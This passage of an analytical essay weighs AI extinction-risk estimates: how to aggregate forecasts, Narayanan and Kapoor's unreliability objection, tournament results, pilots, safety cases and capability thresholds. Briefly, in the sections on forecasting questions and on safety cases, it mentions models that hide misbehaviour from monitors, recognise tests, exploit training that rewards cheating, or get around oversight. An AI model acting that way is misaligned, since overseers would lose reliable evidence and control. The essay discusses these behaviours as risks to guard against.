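The arithmetic mean makes sense if the experts have different theories of how the world works, one of the theories is right, and nobody knows which. Each expert then has a one-in-five chance of being right, and the total probability is the average of their estimates. This is the model-error formula applied to five arguments instead of one. The most worried expert largely determines the result. Removing the 50% estimate lowers the mean to 2.9%, and adding a second expert at 50% raises it to 18.6%, so whoever chooses the panel has a lot of influence over the result.

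The geometric mean makes more sense if the experts are all estimating the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. However, a single very low estimate can change it a lot. If the expert at 0.1% says one in a million instead, the geometric mean drops from 1.9% to about 0.5%, while the arithmetic mean hardly changes. If any expert says zero, the geometric mean is zero, whatever the others say.

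Geometric means of probabilities also need not add up to 100%. The same experts put the chance of avoiding the catastrophe at 99.9%, 99.5%, 99%, 90% and 50%, which have a geometric mean of 85%. Adding the 1.9% chance of catastrophe gives only 87%, so anyone who bet according to both figures would be open to a Dutch book (a set of bets that loses money whatever happens). Statisticians avoid this by taking the geometric mean of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), which gives a probability of about 2.2% here. If all five experts learn something that doubles their odds, the combined odds also double, whereas the arithmetic mean of the probabilities does not generally update this way.

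For technologies that could cause catastrophe, the arithmetic mean is usually the safer choice, because experts tend to disagree about how the technology works and not just about a measurement. NASA's figures of one in 100 and one in 100,000 have an arithmetic mean of about one in 200 and a geometric mean of about one in 3,200. The arithmetic mean is much closer to the shuttle's eventual record of one in 68, though still too low.

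Experts do not always come to agree after exchanging arguments, as the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament showed in 2022. An analyst should therefore publish the separate estimates and the reasons for them along with any average. At NASA, the average would have concealed that the people who worked on the shuttle were the most worried about it.

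## The objection that such estimates are too unreliable for policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*, think governments should not use these estimates when deciding whether to restrict AI. Their earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), calls them "feelings dressed up as numbers". They object to a government limiting what people may do because someone has put the risk of extinction at 10%, but not to academics making such forecasts or companies relying on them.

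They write that if the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for evidence. They think a forecaster of AI extinction can answer that request in only three ways, and that all three fail.

### Three ways to back up a number

A forecaster could estimate the risk by counting similar cases, known as a reference class. Insurers might use all the drivers in one city, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

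A reader of the essay suggested another reference class, meetings between peoples with very unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs. But both sides were human, and the Aztecs had not designed the Spanish. This class would give a high estimate and past inventions would give a low one, so the result would depend mostly on which class the analyst chose.

The forecaster could instead work from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help scientists calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming. AI has no equivalent theory. Some researchers estimate how much computing power a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but that comparison is unreliable and has no bearing on whether people could control the AI.

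Last, a forecaster's good record on other questions may not justify trust in these estimates, because skill at one kind of question need not carry over to another. For example, few people would believe someone with a fine record on elections who predicted an alien landing.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument. They hold that a liberal government owes an explanation to the people whose freedom it limits, and may not limit that freedom based on disputed beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A company that wants to publish its model's weights can fairly ask why it should give that up, and on this view a forecaster's estimate of 10% does not justify the restriction.

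### The tournament of 2022 and later surveys

Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on short-term questions) took part in four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

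The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes for the long-term questions, so they rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. The method had worked in some earlier tests, including one on the effects of Covid policies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works where there is little evidence to find, since people may then just guess what the others will say.

These were the estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

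| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

An AI expert at the upper quartile therefore gave a risk estimate at least 100 times higher than a superforecaster at the lower quartile. Months of argument changed few minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. Their written reasons also contained a lot of speculation, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

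The two medians are closer together than the extremes are. With eight billion people alive, a 3% risk means 240 million expected deaths, and a 0.38% risk means about 30 million. A government that trusted either figure would consider the risk serious, so the objection has to be that neither deserves any trust.

Estimates in later surveys still vary widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The 1,321 people who answered one version gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, asked a similar question beforehand, gave a mean answer of 50.5%.

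*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a mean estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about three percentage points. In October, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving wrote that he believed there was about a 50% chance that everyone would die because of smarter-than-human AI (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026).

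These people were not all estimating the same thing. Tournament participants estimated the risk of extinction by a fixed date. The researchers answered a question that had no date and also covered permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. Even careful writers mix up the terms. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) criticises an Anthropic researcher for putting the risk above 10% "within the next decade", and a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030.

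### Whether a track record can expose exaggeration

The essay's most technical claim is that nobody could tell from a forecaster's record whether they exaggerate rare dangers. The claim concerns scoring rules, which turn forecasts and outcomes into points. One such rule, the logarithmic score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gives an event a 1% chance scores ln 0.99, or about −0.01, if it does not happen, and ln 0.01, or about −4.6, if it does.

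Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. F always gives the true probability, and G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. They calculate that each forecaster would have to answer on the order of a hundred million questions before F had a 95% chance of the better score. With the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome, each would have to answer about a trillion.

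They reach this result by comparing F's average advantage with the effect of luck. G's floor is ε, here 0.01. F has an advantage only on the 1% of questions where the truth is below the floor, and even there it is small, so the average advantage over all questions is roughly ε². The effect of luck on an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, N. For it to become smaller than the advantage, N has to be about 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. With constant factors included, N is closer to two billion.

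But nearly all of the luck comes from F and G answering different questions. If F happens to get a question about a war that nobody expected, F loses a lot of points and G loses none. If both had answered it, both would have lost about the same number, so the difference between their scores would hardly have changed.

Suppose instead that they answer the same questions, and take one whose true probability *p* is below 1%. If the event does not happen, F gains ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) on G. If it does happen, F loses ln(ε/p). F's average advantage on such a question is therefore

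p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)).

For *p* = 0.5% this is about 0.0015 points. Its average over every *p* from 0 to ε is very close to ε/4, or 0.0025. The variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε/4, so the standard deviation is about 0.05.

After *n* questions, F's expected lead is 0.0025*n* and the standard deviation of that lead is 0.05√*n*. On a bell curve, F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the lead is 1.645 standard deviations:

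n = (1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025)² ≈ 1,100.

If the true probabilities range from 0 to 100%, only one question in a hundred separates F from G, so telling them apart takes a hundred times as many questions, or about a hundred thousand. With the Brier score, the figure is roughly 80,000 instead of a trillion.

The bell curve slightly overstates F's chance of being ahead, because only five or six of those 1,100 unlikely events would happen. An exact calculation puts that chance at about 93% after 1,100 questions and 95% after about 1,400. A forecasting contest could ask 1,400 questions, so the correction doesn't affect the conclusion much.

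Large exaggerations are easier to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million. If that person gave 1% to 300 unrelated events that each had a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none of them would happen. By the 3/*n* rule, that would be surprising if 1% were right. Systematic exaggeration can therefore be detected if forecasters answer enough suitable questions.

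A forecaster who passed this test would still not have shown skill at predicting extinction. The questions would have to resolve within a few years, so they would be about things like small bankruptcies or the eruption of a named volcano. Someone could forecast those well and still be bad at judging whether an AI will turn against its developers. Nobody knows the true probabilities in advance, so the organisers could not be sure of picking only questions below 1%. The test would need about 10.8/ε questions, where ε is the floor, so detecting a floor of one in a million would take about 11 million. Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that exaggeration does not show in a forecaster's record, but right that no existing record validates an estimate of extinction risk.

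### Which way the estimates are likely to err

Their essay also gives reasons to think the estimates are too high. People often go into AI because they expect it to change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. In AI safety circles, a high estimate can signal commitment to the cause. Many forecasters belong to communities that worried about extinction before making any forecasts.

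The Harvard audience fits this account, because people who choose to spend an evening on AI risk are not typical. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Critics of the researcher survey similarly suspect that worried people were more likely to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports the complaint that such speculation draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and working conditions. The researcher survey's organiser replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods.

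Other pressures push estimates down. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and people who have never encountered an argument are unlikely to give it the right weight. People who build AI for a living also have a financial reason to think it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that there are reasons for underestimation, but they find these less persuasive and leave them out because they think only advocates of restrictions have to defend their estimates.

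One of their suspected biases is not really a bias. A forecaster who says zero and turns out to be wrong gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose a figure towards the top of their range. Suppose someone finds three theories equally plausible, and these put the risk at 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%. The middle figure is 0.1%, but the scoring rule rewards the average:

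(0.01 + 0.1 + 10) / 3 ≈ 3.4%.

The average is also the right figure for a decision, as it is with experts who hold rival theories. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that readers may take 3.4% as a typical guess when most of it comes from one theory. The forecaster can prevent this by publishing all three figures.

### Deciding without a number

The first commenter on the essay asks whether uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low. Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless write that policies to restrict AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk". This claim compares the probability of extinction with and without restrictions, and they have no reference class or tested theory for that comparison either. They support it by arguing that restrictions would leave everyone dependent on a few models. If an argument is enough to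 support their claim, it should also be enough for people who disagree with them.

Those who raise this objection recommend policies that fit a range of possible estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Most of their critics agree, but also want the policies to work if the risk is high. Requiring companies to report incidents does good if the risk is negligible, but may do very little if it is high. To decide how much to give up in one case for the sake of the other, a government has to judge how likely each is. A government that refuses to write this judgement down still makes it, but nobody else can examine it.

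Words are a poor substitute for numerical estimates. When an American intelligence analyst asked 23 NATO officers what percentages they attached to phrases such as "highly unlikely", their answers varied widely. Numbers can also mislead. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times the figure they would accept from an optimist, and conclude that people turn vague fears into numbers and then back into vague fears. But they could spot the confusion only because Khan had given a figure.

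Stated probabilities also let people catch one another's mistakes. A reply to the essay from the forecasting community imagines a sceptic who puts extinction from AI at one in a million. The sceptic gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The example was supposed to show how numbers clarify a disagreement, but the sceptic's numbers contradict each other. An attack followed by extinction already has a probability of

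0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. Somebody who had said only "very unlikely, but I'd worry more after an attack" could have held the same inconsistent beliefs for years.

The same reply includes the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. While newspapers disagreed about whether Russia would invade, the average forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. This is good evidence that numerical forecasts can be useful for unusual events, though Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of wars and elections. Wars have happened before, and it was soon clear whether Russia had invaded.

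A more practical difficulty is that a single probability of extinction does not tell a government what its own decision would change. Say that the risk is 10% without regulation and 1% with it, and a forecaster thinks regulation has a 90% chance of passing (all figures invented). The forecaster's overall estimate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%.

A minister who reads "1.9%" might decide that regulation is unnecessary, and so raise the risk to 10%. Forecasters can avoid this by giving a separate estimate for each policy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes attempts to measure how well AI systems answer questions of this type. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier and found that they did much worse on "if this, then what" questions than on ordinary ones. The Institute is now using a strategy game in which researchers can go back, change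 one decision and watch what follows, which is impossible with a real AI policy.

### Who has to justify what

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions because restrictions limit freedom. That is a good reason to make a government explain itself. A restriction is certain to burden identifiable people today, and officials can abuse powers they claim in the name of safety.

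Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, share some of these worries, though they think the study of global catastrophe is vital. They warn that emergency measures against one catastrophe could make another more likely. They also show how an apparently factual estimate can depend on a moral view. On Bostrom's definition, a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology counts as an existential catastrophe. Two people could therefore agree on everything that will happen and still report different levels of existential risk. Cremer and Kemp think the public should have more say in such judgements because the people who make them now are unrepresentative.

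But a company that builds a dangerous AI also imposes a risk on people who did not agree to it. Reasonable people can reject the belief that the AI is safe, just as they can reject the belief that it will kill them. Governments already require aircraft manufacturers to show that a new design is safe before it carries passengers, without anyone first having to prove that it will crash. The principle that the state must justify itself therefore doesn't settle who has to prove what about AI. It would do so only if building the AI affected nobody except the people who chose to build or use it, which is the point in dispute.

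It makes more sense for the burden of proof to depend on the proposed action. A rule that companies must report serious failures costs little, and a government can repeal it, so a plausible danger is enough to support it. A worldwide ban on an entire line of research would need far stronger evidence, as would a company's decision to release something that nobody could recall.

The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria justified restraint with reasons that other biologists could check, and several of them gave up their own research even though there was no agreed estimate of the chance of disaster. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor to the extent that reasons matter more than numbers, but it also shows that people can justify restraint without a reliable estimate.

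### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Another worry about multiplying probabilities by stakes is that a big enough loss can justify anything. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice.

Bostrom illustrated the problem with an unarmed mugger who asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with something far more valuable. Pascal doubts it, so the mugger raises the offer. If Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the mugger is telling the truth, an offer worth more than a quadrillion wallets makes handing over the wallet the better bet. If the probability is *p*, the mugger needs to promise only a little more than 1/*p* times the wallet's value.

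Arguments about extinction can take this form when they count everyone who might ever live. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save ten billion lives on average, more than the number of people alive today. Another estimate counts 10⁵⁸ simulated lives, so even a cut of one in 10⁴⁰ would outweigh every other cause. Nobody can distinguish a real effect from a mistake at that scale, and a rival could win the argument by inventing a larger number.

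Philosophers have suggested ignoring probabilities below some threshold, or putting an upper limit on how much any outcome can count. But a threshold of one in a million would let someone ignore a 1% risk by splitting it into 20,000 smaller ones, and an upper limit implies that beyond some point, further deaths hardly matter. Most people nevertheless accept some limit of this kind in practice. Otherwise they would hand their wallets to a mugger who promised a large enough reward, however unlikely he was to deliver it.

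None of this applies to a believable estimate of 1%, which is well above any sensible threshold. People insure their homes against smaller risks, and engineers redesign reactors because of much smaller ones. A 1% chance of losing eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations.

Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether it matters if policymakers believe the risk is 1% instead of 0.01%, and reply that a belief in 1% could lead to drastic measures, such as stopping AI development. An invented case shows how much depends on the difference. Suppose a pause in development would cost a million lives through delayed medical research. It is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than

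1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.0125 percentage points.

If the risk is 1%, a pause that removed one-eightieth of it would break even, but if the risk is 0.01%, even a pause that removed all of it would lose more lives than it saved. A 1% risk does not automatically justify a pause, because a pause might not reduce the risk or might make it worse. But choosing one estimate over the other can reverse the decision, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right to want to know where an estimate comes from before a government acts on it.

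A single donor or researcher may be closer to Pascal's position than a government is. If the total risk is 1%, one person's work might change it by a billionth. Voters are in a similar position, since one vote hardly ever decides an election, but most people don't consider voting irrational. One person's effect is small because they contribute a small part of a large effort, whereas the mugger is unlikely to pay because his story is almost certainly false.

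### What short-term forecasts show

By 2025, outcomes were available for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On average, the superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the results that AI achieved on four tests of mathematics and language, compared with 24.6% from the experts. AI also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%.

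Both groups also overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change.

Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who trusted the extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because research showed that trained forecasters outperform subject experts. These results weaken that advice for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of extinction.

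Most forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress. In October, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecast, bolder than most, was that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September 2026.

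Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, however, looked at a different set of forecasts and found that the median was mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on a hacking test, where AI beat the forecast by 20 percentage points. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now. Forecasters seem to have done worst over longer periods, and worse on AI's capabilities than on its economic effects.

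A long list of misses in the same direction is also less damning than it looks, because nearly all of them could come from the single mistake of expecting the faster progress after 2024 to slow down again. They would then be closer to one large error repeated many times than to dozens of separate errors.

This error matters for extinction estimates, but only up to a point. To get to extinction from a superhuman AI by 2100, somebody has to build one by then, and it has to destroy humanity. Suppose a forecaster gave the first a 20% chance and the second, if the first happened, a 2% chance. The total is

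0.20 × 0.02 = 0.4%,

close to the superforecasters' median in 2022. If the pace of progress since then persuades this forecaster that superhuman AI is 95% likely, the total rises to 1.9%. It cannot go above 2% unless the forecaster also changes the second figure. Fast progress might be a reason to raise that figure, since it leaves less time for safety research, or to lower it a little if AI does much of the research. Scores on mathematics tests cannot show which.

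Evidence about the second figure has to come from questions on which optimists and pessimists make different predictions. They could predict, for instance, how often next year's models will hide misbehaviour from monitors, or whether a repair will still work on a more capable model. If one side were consistently more accurate, governments would have a reason to trust its account of how AI systems behave. They would still have to decide how far that account applies to an AI much more capable than any tested. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030 and includes whether Bostrom will say that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so the answer will mainly test their views on how fast AI will advance.

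AI forecasters may soon answer many of these questions more cheaply than people can. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but not by a statistically significant margin. Alexander says AI progress is the exception, because the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

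Language models have no better record of predicting extinction than anyone else. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI researchers' question to 241 models from 33 developers. The typical answer was 10%, but the models had learned from much of the same human writing, so their agreement is closer to one repeated opinion than to 241 separate ones.

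## Rules that combine limited trials with analysis beforehand

Even when forecasters disagree, governments and companies can postpone a decision until they know more, or run a trial whose failure they could survive before deciding. Economists worked out how to calculate the value of postponing in the 1970s, and decision-makers can use the same calculation to tell when a trial is worth running.

### The value of waiting

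In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions that cannot be undone, such as building on a wild valley. A government that waits can still build later, so if it expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, waiting has a value of its own, called option value.

Arrow and Fisher showed that this holds even for a decision-maker who cares only about the average result. Henry showed that planners who act as if the average outcome were certain choose the irreversible act too often.

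Suppose a technology is safe with probability 90%, in which case releasing it gains 100, and dangerous with probability 10%, in which case releasing it loses 500. (All the figures in this example and the next are invented.) Releasing it now is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40.

Releasing the technology now has an expected value of 40. If a year of laboratory work would show for certain whether it is dangerous, the developer could wait and release it only if it is safe, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 = 90. Waiting is better by 50, minus the value lost to the year's delay.

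The advantage comes entirely from the laboratory work. If nobody does it, the developer faces the same choice a year later with the same 10% risk. Wildavsky's point was that some dangers appear only in use. A developer can't learn about those by waiting and has to use the technology somewhere, on some scale.

### What a pilot is worth

If the loss from a release that goes wrong rises to 2,000, full release is worth 90 − 200 = −110. Not building the technology is worth 0, so a developer with only those two options should not build it.

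The developer's third option is to run a pilot, then cancel the technology if the pilot finds a danger and release it otherwise. Suppose the pilot detects a real danger 70% of the time, never raises a false alarm, and itself causes the disaster in 1% of dangerous cases.

| What happens | Probability | Result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology is safe and the developer releases it | 90% | +100 | +90 |
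| It is dangerous and the pilot causes the disaster | 0.1% | −2,000 | −2 |
| It is dangerous and the pilot detects this | 6.93% | 0 | 0 |
| It is dangerous, the pilot misses this and the developer releases it | 2.97% | −2,000 | −59.4 |

The total is about 29, so the pilot makes it worth trying a technology that nobody should build without one. If the detection rate is 50%, the last row becomes −99 and the total falls to about −11. The total breaks even at a detection rate of about 56%.

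After a clean pilot, releasing the technology is worthwhile only if the remaining risk is below 100/2,100, or about 4.8%. If the pilot has a 70% chance of detecting a problem, a clean result lowers the risk from 10% to 3.2%. If the chance is only 50%, a clean result lowers the risk to 5.2%, so the developer should cancel regardless of the result and has no reason to run the pilot.

With these figures, detection matters more than containment. The 70% pilot could cause the disaster in 21% of dangerous cases and still break even. But if the possible loss is 200,000 instead of 2,000, even a pilot that detects every danger is worth 90 − 200 = −110, because the 1% chance of an accident during the pilot now carries an expected loss of 200. The accident rate would have to fall below 0.45% for this pilot to do better than break even. So the choice depends on how informative and how well contained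 the pilot is, and containment matters more as the possible loss grows.

Containing a trial often conflicts with learning from it. A test in a sealed laboratory is well contained but may reveal little about what happens when millions of people use the technology.

### Asilomar

Biologists faced this choice in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

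In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, including those that would put tumour virus DNA or toxin genes into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The following February, about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should happen next.

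The scientists agreed that most of the work could resume, with containment matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. Moving genes between bacteria that already exchange them in nature needed little more than ordinary laboratory care, while riskier combinations needed sealed rooms and filtered air. They also wanted to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, so that containment would not depend on physical barriers alone. They kept a few experiments off limits, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

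The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research in the United States, turned these ideas into detailed rules in 1976. Scientists then tested some of the fears. In a maximum-containment laboratory, they put DNA from a mouse virus into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not catch the virus. As results like this came in, the NIH relaxed its rules, and by the early 1980s most of the experiments needed no special precautions. Starting with strict rules preserved option value, because regulators can relax a rule at any time but cannot recall an escaped organism.

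People still disagree about whether Asilomar is a good model. Its admirers point out that scientists stopped promising work before anyone was hurt, and that nobody has traced an epidemic to the research they allowed. Some participants, including James Watson, later thought the pause was an overreaction. Other critics complain that the scientists left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and gave the public almost no part in the decision. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard for several months until a panel of residents had examined them.

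The clean record is weak evidence that the containment would have held, because the experiments turned out to be much less dangerous than people had feared and a leak would probably have done no harm. Asilomar does show that scientists can agree to stop, and later agree on when to start again. Their conditions were unusually good, since only a small number of laboratories could do the work, the pause lasted about seven months, and hardly anyone yet had money at stake. Berg warned in 2008 that once company scientists dominate a field, it is too late for this approach. AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2017 and signed a list of principles, but did not agree to postpone any experiments.

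### Thresholds and staged release

AI companies use a similar idea in their if-then commitments, which tie safeguards to capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of three leading developers. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment if protections are inadequate, and try to measure a model's full abilities, typically during training and both before and after release.

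Staged release resembles a series of pilots. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes three stages. Researchers first study a model in an isolated environment, then employees use it under close monitoring, and finally customers get access, with protections against large-scale misuse. At each stage the company learns more about the model but contains it less, and it has to review the model before moving to the next.

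A second stage helps only if it catches dangers that the first one missed. In the example above, adding a second pilot with the same detection and accident rates would raise the value from about 29 to about 70 if the two missed dangers independently. If the second missed exactly the same dangers as the first, it would add nothing.

### Safety cases

A company needs an argument as well as test results to decide whether to go ahead, and a safety case is meant to supply that argument. It states what the system is for and where people will use it, then gives the reasons and evidence for thinking it acceptably safe there. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and they have since spread to fields such as aerospace, cars and healthcare. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that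 AI companies write them too, and that governments consider using them to check whether companies comply with future rules.

An AI company might argue, for example, that a model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent. The company would need evidence that the model fails the relevant tests, and reasons to think that the tests cover the difficult steps, that the results reflect the model's full ability, and that nobody could cheaply improve the model afterwards. A critic can then challenge a specific step in the argument.

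Feakins and colleagues think most of the work on AI safety cases uses the name but leaves out much of the method. In aerospace or nuclear power, engineers start the case when they start the design and revise it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout, and firing birds into it is one check among many. Safety cases for AI have mostly come at the end, as arguments that a finished model did nothing dangerous in tests. That is a serious weakness if a model can recognise tests, because the argument then depends on evidence the model can spoil.

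In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its guidelines of 28 September 2026, OpenAI says it should require structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

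*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu (卜), describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training, which require documents covering alignment training, containment and monitoring. Staff should find and fix training exercises that reward cheating, and track whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. They should also keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions. If a high-priority alert goes unanswered past a deadline, the training run pauses automatically.

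Someone outside the training team then writes a dissent report that describes any weaknesses they find in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff later discover something that undermines the argument, such as a new security flaw, they are supposed to be ready to pause every run it affects.

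These rules address several of the failures behind the Hugging Face break-in, including alerts that staff did not connect in time. OpenAI was still introducing the rules when it published them, so they have almost no track record yet.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It combines scenarios and risk estimates in one procedure.

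A company that signs must identify the large-scale risks its model could pose and write scenarios for each one. It then tests the model, works out how the model's abilities might lead to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a number, a range or a position on a scale. The company must also decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, usually by defining tiers of capability, and leave a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it.

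OpenAI (2026) says its compliance framework covers risks from cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

Under the code, a company estimates the risk from a particular model along particular routes. This is closer to what Rasmussen's team did for reactors than to giving one figure for human extinction, so the objection Narayanan and Kapoor would make, that these probabilities are unreliable, has less force. Allowing a position on a scale makes the duty easier to meet, but it may also let a company write "low" without making a claim that later events could contradict. Regulators would learn more from numbers, even wide ranges, because they could compare them with what happened.

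The rules also have to cover models that are never released. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its assessment process to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where they might get around human oversight. An assessment that began at release would have missed the research model responsible for most of the July break-in.

### The proposal for limits on capability

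On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed thresholds for the whole industry. Constantin reports that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring ability by perplexity, which Pachocki (2026) had put forward eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a way to compare developers and inform shared safety standards.

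Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers split the text into small pieces called tokens, usually words or parts of words, and record the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂, …, p_N, the loss is the average of −ln p, and

perplexity = e^loss.

For two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would stop companies from training models whose perplexity fell below some figure until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough.

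Perplexity is attractive as a measure because it keeps improving smoothly long after a model has reached full marks on ordinary tests. But it is difficult to compare between companies, because they can split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the same sentence a total probability of one in a million. If one company splits the sentence into six tokens and the other splits it into three, their models' perplexities are 10 and 100, although both predict the sentence equally well. Measuring per character would solve that problem, but companies also train on different texts.

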